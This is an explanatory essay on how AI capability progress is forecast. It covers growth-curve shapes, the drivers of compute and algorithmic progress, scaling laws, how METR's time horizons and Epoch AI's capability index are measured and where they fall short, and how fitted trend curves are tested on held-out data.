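# How AI capability progress is modelled, and whether its surprises come from recombining known methods

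## Curve shapes and what drives AI progress

Most forecasters of AI progress start with a capability curve, which plots a measure of what the best AI systems can do against time. They fit a mathematical shape to past results and extend it into the future. The aim is to estimate what AI systems will be able to do in one, three and ten years, and how confident one can be in those estimates. Progress has sometimes departed from its earlier trend, and researchers disagree about what causes these surprises. One proposed cause is recombination, which means making something new by joining known components.

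Uncertainty about AI progress grows quickly the further ahead one forecasts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in METR's original data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Purely as an illustration, if the slower pace held indefinitely, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold in one year, 35-fold in three and roughly 145,000-fold in ten. At the faster pace, it would grow 10-fold, about 1,000-fold and roughly 11-billion-fold over the same periods. Although both forecasts assume exponential growth, they differ by a factor of 3 after one year and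 75,000 after ten.

### The shapes

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period and follows $y = a + bt$, where $y$ is the quantity, $t$ is time and $b$ is the slope. Exponential growth multiplies the quantity by the same factor in every period and follows $y = y_0 e^{kt}$, where $y_0$ is the starting value and $k$ is the growth rate. Its doubling time is constant at $\ln 2 / k$, or about $0.69/k$.

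Under superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The extreme case is the hyperbolic curve, $y = A/(T-t)$, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit in before the date $T$, and $y$ goes to infinity as $t$ approaches $T$. No real quantity can do that, so a good hyperbolic fit implies that something outside the formula will stop the growth before $T$.

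The equation $dy/dt = r y^p$ connects these curves by relating the speed of growth to the level already reached. It gives a straight line when $p = 0$, an exponential when $p = 1$ and a hyperbola when $p = 2$. Epidemiologists use values of $p$ from 0 to 1 to model the early weeks of an outbreak. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) uses this range too, and its more flexible models add a term that slows growth.

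That slowing term produces an S-curve. The standard case, the logistic curve, obeys

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right), \qquad y = \frac{L}{1 + \frac{L-y_0}{y_0}\,e^{-kt}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling. While $y$ is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As $y$ approaches $L$ the bracket falls to zero. The inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, comes at exactly half the ceiling. That last fact is peculiar to symmetric curves like the logistic. A Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has its inflection at about 37% of the ceiling. Someone who correctly spots an inflection at a level of 50 would thus infer a ceiling of 100 from one formula and 136 from the other.

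Two more shapes allow for a sudden change at a particular date. A trend with a break in slope follows $y = a + bt$ until some date $t_b$ and then gains an extra $c(t - t_b)$, so it moves steadily further from the old line. A trend with a one-off jump rises by a fixed amount $J$ at one date and then continues at its old slope.

Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced. On this axis an exponential is a straight line, a hyperbola still bends upward, and a logistic curve starts straight and then flattens. This makes the names of trends confusing. For example, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting trends, so its "linear" trend is exponential in hours and its "exponential" trend is double-exponential. The same analysis uses no logarithm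 for Epoch AI's own Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, and finds that the highest ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the measure and the axis.

### Why early data fit several shapes

Start four curves at 1 with a growth rate of 1 per unit of time (again for illustration). At time 0.1 the straight line stands at 1.100, a logistic curve with ceiling 100 at 1.104, the exponential at 1.105 and the hyperbola at 1.111. Measurement error of one or two percent would hide all the differences. The hyperbola then pulls away fast, since it reaches infinity at time 1. The exponential and the logistic stay together for much longer:

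| Time | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.71 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 7.34 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 35.5 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 60 |

At time 2 the quantity has grown about sevenfold, and a ceiling of 100 makes it only 6% lower than it would be with no ceiling. If scores are uncertain by 10%, a forecaster at time 2 has no good grounds for choosing between a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 and no ceiling, but by time 5 the three forecasts differ greatly.

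*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why better curve-fitting doesn't solve this problem. Early observations provide plenty of information about the growth rate $k$ but almost none about the ceiling $L$, because $L$ affects growth only through the factor $1 - y/L$. At the start of the example, that factor is 0.99 with a ceiling of 100 and 0.999 with a ceiling of 1,000. After the inflection point, new data narrow the estimate of $L$ but not of $k$.

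The problem is worse if the slowdown starts late. The logistic formula assumes that the proportional growth rate falls gradually from the very beginning, but Sandberg and colleagues construct S-curves that grow exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow only after that. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level would not distinguish one ceiling from another. Sandberg and colleagues give the spread of a new technology as a realistic example. If the first buyers differ from the majority, sales to them can't be used to predict how many people will buy in the end. Fitting a logistic curve to such data still produces a number for the ceiling, but the number comes from the choice of formula. One paper from July 2020 used this kind of curve to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. Fourteen months later the count was at least ten times that.

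### What pushes the curve

It is hard to predict AI progress from the past curve alone, so it helps to look at the inputs that drive it. The five most important are computing power, data, algorithms, money and researchers.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power ("compute") used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Cheaper hardware explains only part of this, since chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Much of the rest comes from higher spending, with the cost of training rising 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that computing and infrastructure cost the AI company Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, and that its spending is growing 4-fold a year. That pace can't last a decade, because ten more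 years of it, starting from $40 billion a year, would bring annual spending to about $42,000 trillion, hundreds of times what the world economy produces.

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers multiply this gain in efficiency by the actual training compute to get a quantity called effective compute. How fast efficiency improves is hard to estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and says the guess might change with the day. Since training compute grows 5-fold a year, that interval implies that effective compute grows between 10-fold and 250-fold a year.

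These inputs also depend on each other. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations one by one from small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations known from the literature added less than another factor of 10. Much of the missing gain came from algorithms whose advantage grows with scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM design in one small experiment and 26 times less in one 30 times larger. The experiments were far below the frontier, but if this pattern holds there, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and forecasters shouldn't extend the two trends separately.

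Of the inputs to AI progress, researchers' work is the most likely to change in kind, because AI now does part of it. Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, and this research feedback is the main reason to take superexponential curves seriously. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets a METR investigation of Anthropic as evidence that progress there is already twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

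### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a statistical relationship between the inputs to training and the quality of the resulting model. The best-known ones concern training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. In OpenAI's 2020 results, the loss falls as a power of compute, $\text{loss} \propto C^{-0.05}$, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that with such a small exponent, halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times. The law is smooth and has held up well, but it describes steeply diminishing returns.

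Abilities improve much less regularly than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, as loss fell, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The test set-up also mattered. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one laboratory's version and an irregular one in another's, which differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. Loss improves more smoothly partly because it averages over a huge number of small predictions, while a task score usually counts only whole correct answers and can stay at chance level until a model gets several steps right together. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a better choice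 of metric reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Loss is still informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of data to the same loss end up with similar abilities, even when their size or architecture differs. But the link between loss and ability changes when the data changes. The 39% comes mostly from small models on older tests, so I would not assume the exact figure holds for frontier systems.

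### From inputs to dates

A scaling law relates quality to inputs, so predicting a curve over time also requires a forecast of the inputs. If a score gains a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows exponentially, the score rises in a straight line over time. Forethought's article cites o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model (a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering), as an example of the first condition. o1's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose with the logarithm of compute. A straight line on the ECI may likewise depend on exponentially growing effort, in which case it would bend once that growth slowed.

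### The trend and the breaks in it

Arguments about where AI is heading often run two disputes together: what the underlying trend looks like, and how often events break it.

*Position* argues that METR's data do not support exponential growth, and fits them with an S-curve that has already passed its inflection point. A logistic curve past its inflection point is above half its ceiling, so it cannot double again. The continued doubling that Kinniment and colleagues report is therefore strong evidence against that fit. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues more generally that exponential growth always ends, but not necessarily when somebody analyses it. At the other extreme, some forecasters expect research feedback to keep shortening the doubling time.

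The arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 shows why breaks need separate treatment. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 ECI points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In June 2024 the leading model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130. Extending the 6-point slope would have given about 142 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. Roughly 5 points of this 20-point gap came from a jump when o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, appeared, and the other 15 came from the steeper slope afterwards. The size of the jump is uncertain because the 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133 to 138.

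Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* describes much the same history as a change in slope in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, with no jump. The two descriptions give nearly the same forecast for the coming year. Over ten years their forecasts can differ considerably, because a forecaster who believes in jumps has to allow for more of them. It is also hard to tell during a fast stretch whether it will last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* treated the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 as about two years of ordinary progress gained early, and guessed that a slowdown would follow in 2026 or 2027. METR's figures had shown no slowdown by November 2026.

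Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, expects many such breaks over a decade. Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI already performs at some minimal level, but thinks it fails for tasks that AI can't yet do, because there is no trend to extend. The essay reproduces a 2016 table of important AI abilities that doesn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering.

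## Choosing what to measure

Forecasters can extend a trend only if somebody has measured it, and the choice of measure can determine the shape of the curve before anyone collects data. The most common measure is the percentage of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. Scores can't rise above 100%, so on any benchmark that models eventually master, they will level off even if the models keep improving.

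Suppose the ability of a series of models rises by 10 points a year, from 120 to 180. Let the chance of a correct answer be $\sigma(0.1(\text{ability} - 140))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The yearly scores are then 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Someone who saw only the last four scores would conclude that progress was stalling. The final step adds just 3 percentage points but removes more than half of the remaining errors.

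It is also hard to find one test that covers the whole history of language models, because early systems would score zero on questions that challenge today's. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, point out that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions against the best models of the time, which biases any comparison with people. The paper introduced METR's time horizon, a measure with no built-in maximum.

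### How METR measures a time horizon

The original version used 170 tasks from three collections. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 single-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take from a minute to about 30 hours. One of the short tasks is to find a fact on Wikipedia. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. The third collection, RE-Bench, has seven machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026.

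METR first pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length $t$ is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The calculation leaves out failed attempts, which made up nearly half of those on HCAST and RE-Bench (272 of 558).

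METR connects each AI model to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and has it attempt every task about six to eight times. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model cheated the automatic scoring.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Equivalently, the odds of success are $(h/t)^\beta$. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the odds are 4 to 1 on a one-hour task (80%), 1 to 1 on a four-hour task (50%) and 1 to 4 on a sixteen-hour task (20%). The fitted $h$ and $\beta$ are the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Similar tasks tend to produce similar results, so METR gives less weight to each task in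 a large family. A family of 16 similar tasks counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times as much under equal weighting.

The 50% time horizon is $h$, the task length at which the curve crosses one half. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86.

METR finally plots each model's horizon against its release date. The dates aren't used to fit the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The formula therefore doesn't build in exponential growth, and the horizons could also have risen in a straight line or stayed flat.

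### What a horizon of two hours means

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. At its 50% horizon, a model mostly has some tasks it can do and some it can't, and you can't tell which from human time alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian see the same pattern across METR's data, where 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task ended in all passes or all fails. If the attempts were independent, about 60% should have.

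The two hours are also how long the work takes METR's contractors, who come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. When METR had people fix issues in its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained that code. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will replace two hours of an experienced employee's work may therefore need to look at tasks that METR times at ten hours or more.

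### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI has no stopwatch. It starts from a table of scores, with models down one side and about 50 benchmarks along the other, and many empty cells. The formula for each cell is

$$p = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $p$ is the model's score on the benchmark, $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is an item-response model, a tool that psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. Epoch AI estimates all the $\theta$, $a$ and $b$ values together, choosing those that best reproduce the table. Two models can get comparable ratings without ever taking the same test. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, the fit can place all three on one scale.

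The table doesn't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit. For example, adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. A model at 165 is 15 points above GPT-5, but it isn't meaningfully "10% better", because the zero is arbitrary. The effect of one point on a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's slope and the starting score. With the slope of 0.1 in the earlier illustration, one extra point adds about 2.5 percentage points to a score of 50% but less than 0.2 to a score of 98%.

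METR's formula is the same equation with $\theta = \log h$ and $b = \log t$. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores. As Nguyen and Fithian note, Epoch AI's approach lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its unit harder to interpret.

This also explains why METR's chart curves upward when plotted in hours while the ECI follows a straight line. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon corresponds to an ECI score. Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability from METR's data without converting the estimates into hours, and their rescaled figures matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 would be an exact match).

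### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

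They checked that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting the curve on four and predicting results on the fifth. Their two models beat the straight-line version on all 12 scores they computed. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

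The flat stretch mainly affects how to interpret progress in 2023 and 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* puts the first version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, at 60 minutes. That is about four doublings, three of them below 30 minutes. The growth in the horizon was real, but it probably exaggerates how much the models improved over those two years. There may also be flat or steep stretches among tasks longer than those in the suite, where nobody has looked yet.

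### Errors in the task times

METR's standard analysis treats the human times as exact, but they are rough. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of individual attempts take a time within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. Where no usable human time exists, METR relies on an expert's estimate, and 80% of those fall within a factor of 4. Such estimates cover 29% of all tasks and are most common among the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

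*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

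Multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it shifts the forecast date at which AI passes a given horizon by only about four months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or eight months if it doubles every seven.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose METR's one-minute and one-hour tasks have the right lengths, but its 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours. A rise from one minute to 16 hours looks like 9.9 doublings but is really 8.9, so the true doubling time is 11% longer than the measured one. A rise from one hour to 16 hours looks like four doublings but is really three, so the true doubling time is 33% longer. The error therefore distorts the long-run trend less than it distorts claims about a recent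 acceleration, because the long-run trend covers a much wider range of task lengths. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) acknowledges this problem for the acceleration of 2025. ErnestScribbler identifies a related bias. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and true growth was faster than it looks. METR's public data isn't enough to tell whether this happened.

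The level of a recent model's horizon depends on many other decisions. The first four rows below come from METR's March note and the last from ErnestScribbler:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use a different reasonable success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, small changes for most others |
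| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in task times | About 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% higher |

These corrections don't all move the estimate in the same direction, so no single adjustment is obvious. The fitted curve can also give a model a lower score for better results. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, which stretched it towards long tasks. Without them, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Since a change like this can lower a score by a quarter, a 10% or 20% lead over the previous best model means very little.

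The choice of tasks has a larger effect than any of this. METR's January 2026 revision of its suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. The doubling time measured since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

### Longer and more open-ended tasks

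By May 2026 the best models had outgrown the task suite, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Even a measure whose formula has no maximum is limited in practice by the longest and hardest tasks available. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, though Kinniment and colleagues warn in its title that the capabilities being tested are "getting harder to measure".

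The update also includes tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models design new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers grade the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful, but the grades have risen from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. In the other, models rate philosophical arguments, which they do less well than people. Grades like these show that models are improving, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from them because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

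There are good reasons to think that checkable tasks overstate AI capability. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems that a computer can mark, so they can train on the same kinds of task that METR can score automatically. Newsroom America adds that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from the company's own employees than on METR's original suite. People disagree about how to interpret that gap, and forecasters most need to know whether it is a difference in level or in growth.

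If AI is worse at real work by a constant factor, the same progress arrives later. METR found that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, screen use would trail by 19 to 24 months. If the horizon for screen use grew more slowly, it would fall further behind every year, and forecasts based on the software trend would become increasingly inaccurate.

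The available evidence suggests a difference in the level of models' performance rather than in their rate of improvement. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness" by counting features of real work, such as limited resources and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. This was a weak test, because METR's tasks averaged 3.2 out of a possible 16 on this scale and none scored above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Nobody has run the comparison on very messy work, and Kwa and colleagues accept that the trend could be meaningfully slower for the tasks in a software engineer's job.

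### The missing unit

Better tasks and more careful timing would not solve a more basic problem with the units of measurement. Degrees of temperature are equal units: going from 10 to 11 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 21. Some critics argue that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, and that most talk about the speed of progress assumes them.

Test results show which of two models is better much more reliably than they show how much better it is. If a series of models scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years, progress looks steady. Raising 10 to the power of each score gives 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which keeps the models in the same order but makes progress look explosive. If only the order is reliable, the data can't support one description over the other.

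METR estimated a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. If hours were units of capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale, the update is a little over one doubling. That seems more sensible, but this judgment rests on intuition. The logarithmic pattern may even reflect human working time more than AI progress. If the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder, steady gains in AI ability will appear as exponential growth in the time horizon.

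The ECI has the same problem, though less visibly. The gaps between its scores depend on using a logistic function and assuming it has the same shape for every benchmark. Other S-shaped functions would give nearly the same ranking but different gaps. The benchmarks also change as models improve, because researchers write new tests around what current systems can almost do. Both the ECI and the time horizon turned upward in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Around the same time, many new benchmarks for multi-step problems entered the ECI, and the best models moved from METR's shortest tasks to longer ones. Multi-step tasks magnify small improvements. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 95% to 97%, the chance of finishing a 20-step task rises from 36% to 54%. Some of the upturn could therefore come from the tests, in which case the agreement between the two measures is weaker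 evidence than it seems. Nobody has shown how large this effect is.

Several kinds of claim hold whichever scale is used. Stretching the scale never changes the order of the models, so rankings hold as long as the gap between two models is larger than the measurement error. The dates on which models passed a threshold also stay the same, such as the first day on which a model could complete half of METR's eight-hour tasks. It also remains true that the horizon in hours has grown exponentially on METR's tasks, because that claim specifies its unit. Hours of human work are useful to count, since employers pay for them, but METR cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over.

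Claims fail when they go from a particular measure to capability in general. "Twice as capable" is one example, and "AI improved more this year than last year" is another, unless the speaker means improvement on a named scale. Claims of diminishing returns and claims of explosive growth fail for the same reason.

In a forecast of when models will reach a threshold, the threshold is clear, but the predicted date depends on the scale on which the forecaster draws a straight line. Suppose the horizon was 4 hours a year ago and is 16 hours now. A straight line through the hours gains 12 hours a year and reaches 160 hours, about a month of work, in 12 years. A straight line through the logarithms multiplies the horizon by 4 every year and reaches 160 hours in 20 months. To choose between them, the forecaster has to check which line has better predicted later models, because arguments about the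 true nature of capability can't settle it.

### Questions to ask of a measure

Several of the questions below are adapted from Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for measures like METR's. The questions apply equally well to a new benchmark or a company's internal figures.

- Would success on these tasks count as the ability in the forecast? If the forecast is about jobs, the tasks should include unclear goals, other people and background knowledge, most of which METR's suite leaves out.
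- Does the stated difficulty predict which tasks AI fails? Human time does so for METR's software tasks as a whole but did so poorly for its tests of video understanding. OpenAI found that the price of freelance software jobs was unrelated to its model's success rate on them.
- Does a step on the scale mean the same at the bottom as at the top? If not, growth rates from different periods aren't comparable.
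- How many tasks can the best model still not do? Once few remain, the score depends heavily on the formula and on a handful of results.
- Who chose the tasks, and when? METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, and that choice could affect how fast they appear to improve.
- Has the set of tasks changed during the period? A revised suite needs old and new models tested on the same version before anyone compares them.
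- How reliable does the AI need to be? Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty, and no such collection exists.

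## Fitting several curves and testing them on later data

Forecasters who agree on a measure can still fit different curves to the same data. To choose between the curves, they can set aside the most recent results (called held-out data), fit each curve to the older ones, and see which comes closest to the held-out data.

### Why a close fit proves little

A curve's R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. People often defend a curve by quoting its R², but a straight line gets a high R² on almost any series that keeps rising, even if the line is the wrong shape.

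For example, six half-yearly scores, invented for illustration, might be 10, 12, 15, 19, 24 and 30. The best straight line through the first four has an R² of 0.98, but it predicts a fifth score of 21.5 instead of 24. The best line through the first five has an R² of 0.97 and predicts a sixth score of 26.5 instead of 30. The predictions are too low by 2.5 and 3.5. A crude rule that repeats the latest gain predicts 23 and 29, which are each too low by only 1.

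A more flexible curve can get an even higher R² without predicting any better. A polynomial with as many adjustable numbers as there are data points passes through every point exactly, including the measurement errors. A small sample can also easily produce a high R². *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, predicted METR's time horizons from benchmark results, using about 60% of the models for fitting and the rest for testing. Its combined index had an R² of 0.85. FrontierMath, a single mathematics benchmark, had 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. Two other benchmarks had a negative R², so guessing the average every time would have worked better.

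Held-out data can also show when extra flexibility improves predictions. METR had tried replacing the straight line in its success formula with a flexible curve for each AI system, but this didn't improve predictions on held-out tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one curve to all the systems together, and this did improve those predictions.

However, these tests hid random models or groups of tasks, so most of the hidden points lay between points used in the fit. A test of forecasting has to hide the latest results.

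### The procedure

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran such a test to check whether AI progress had sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The test had five steps.

1. **Choose the models.** The usual choice is every model that beat all earlier ones on release. Such a series can never fall, and it leaves out disappointing releases. Epoch AI therefore also tried the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two further versions tracked the best score day by day, because otherwise a period with many releases can look like a period of fast progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

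2. **Fit several shapes.** Epoch AI fitted eight: a straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models, a line that could bend once, and five curves that steepen by different amounts, up to a hyperbola. None of the eight has a ceiling, so the comparison doesn't test S-curves like the one in *Position*.

3. **Predict later results.** For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and predicted everything after that. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, and so on to the end of the data. This is expanding-window validation. It puts each curve repeatedly in the position of a forecaster who doesn't know the future.

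4. **Compare the errors.** Epoch AI squared each miss, averaged the squares and took the square root, so large misses count heavily. It did this for the next release and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, having picked six months as the main test in advance. With so many combinations of curves, measures and periods, anyone who picks afterwards can probably find one in which a favourite curve wins.

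5. **Drop a few points.** Epoch AI left out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions, and checked whether a different curve won. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best fits. With 20 observations or fewer, one such rerun is enough. METR's January 2026 data had only 11 record-setting models, so this check matters a good deal. Epoch AI describes it as approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal statistical test.

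### What Epoch AI found

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress from 2023 onward had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

A year earlier, METR had reached a different conclusion. In its March 2025 paper, a single exponential fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola did. METR also rejects the logistic curve, because growth shows no sign of slowing. The March 2025 comparison tested the curves on the same data used to fit them, and few reasoning models existed at the time.

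Epoch AI's result is good evidence of an acceleration but weaker evidence about its shape. On each measure, several of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so the study doesn't establish a single growth rate. The division into two groups is also rough. Around the same time, developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and the study can't separate their effects.

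The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight. In June 2024 there were no public reasoning models, so nobody could have drawn the second line. Epoch AI tested the two groups on later data, but came up with them knowing that reasoning models had arrived. There were also fewer independent tests than refits, because only three six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026 without overlapping, and one unusual model can affect the errors in many of the overlapping periods.

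WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. This may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in training. But the data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other work may not have sped up as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further, using internal figures from OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of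 Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the horizons on real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

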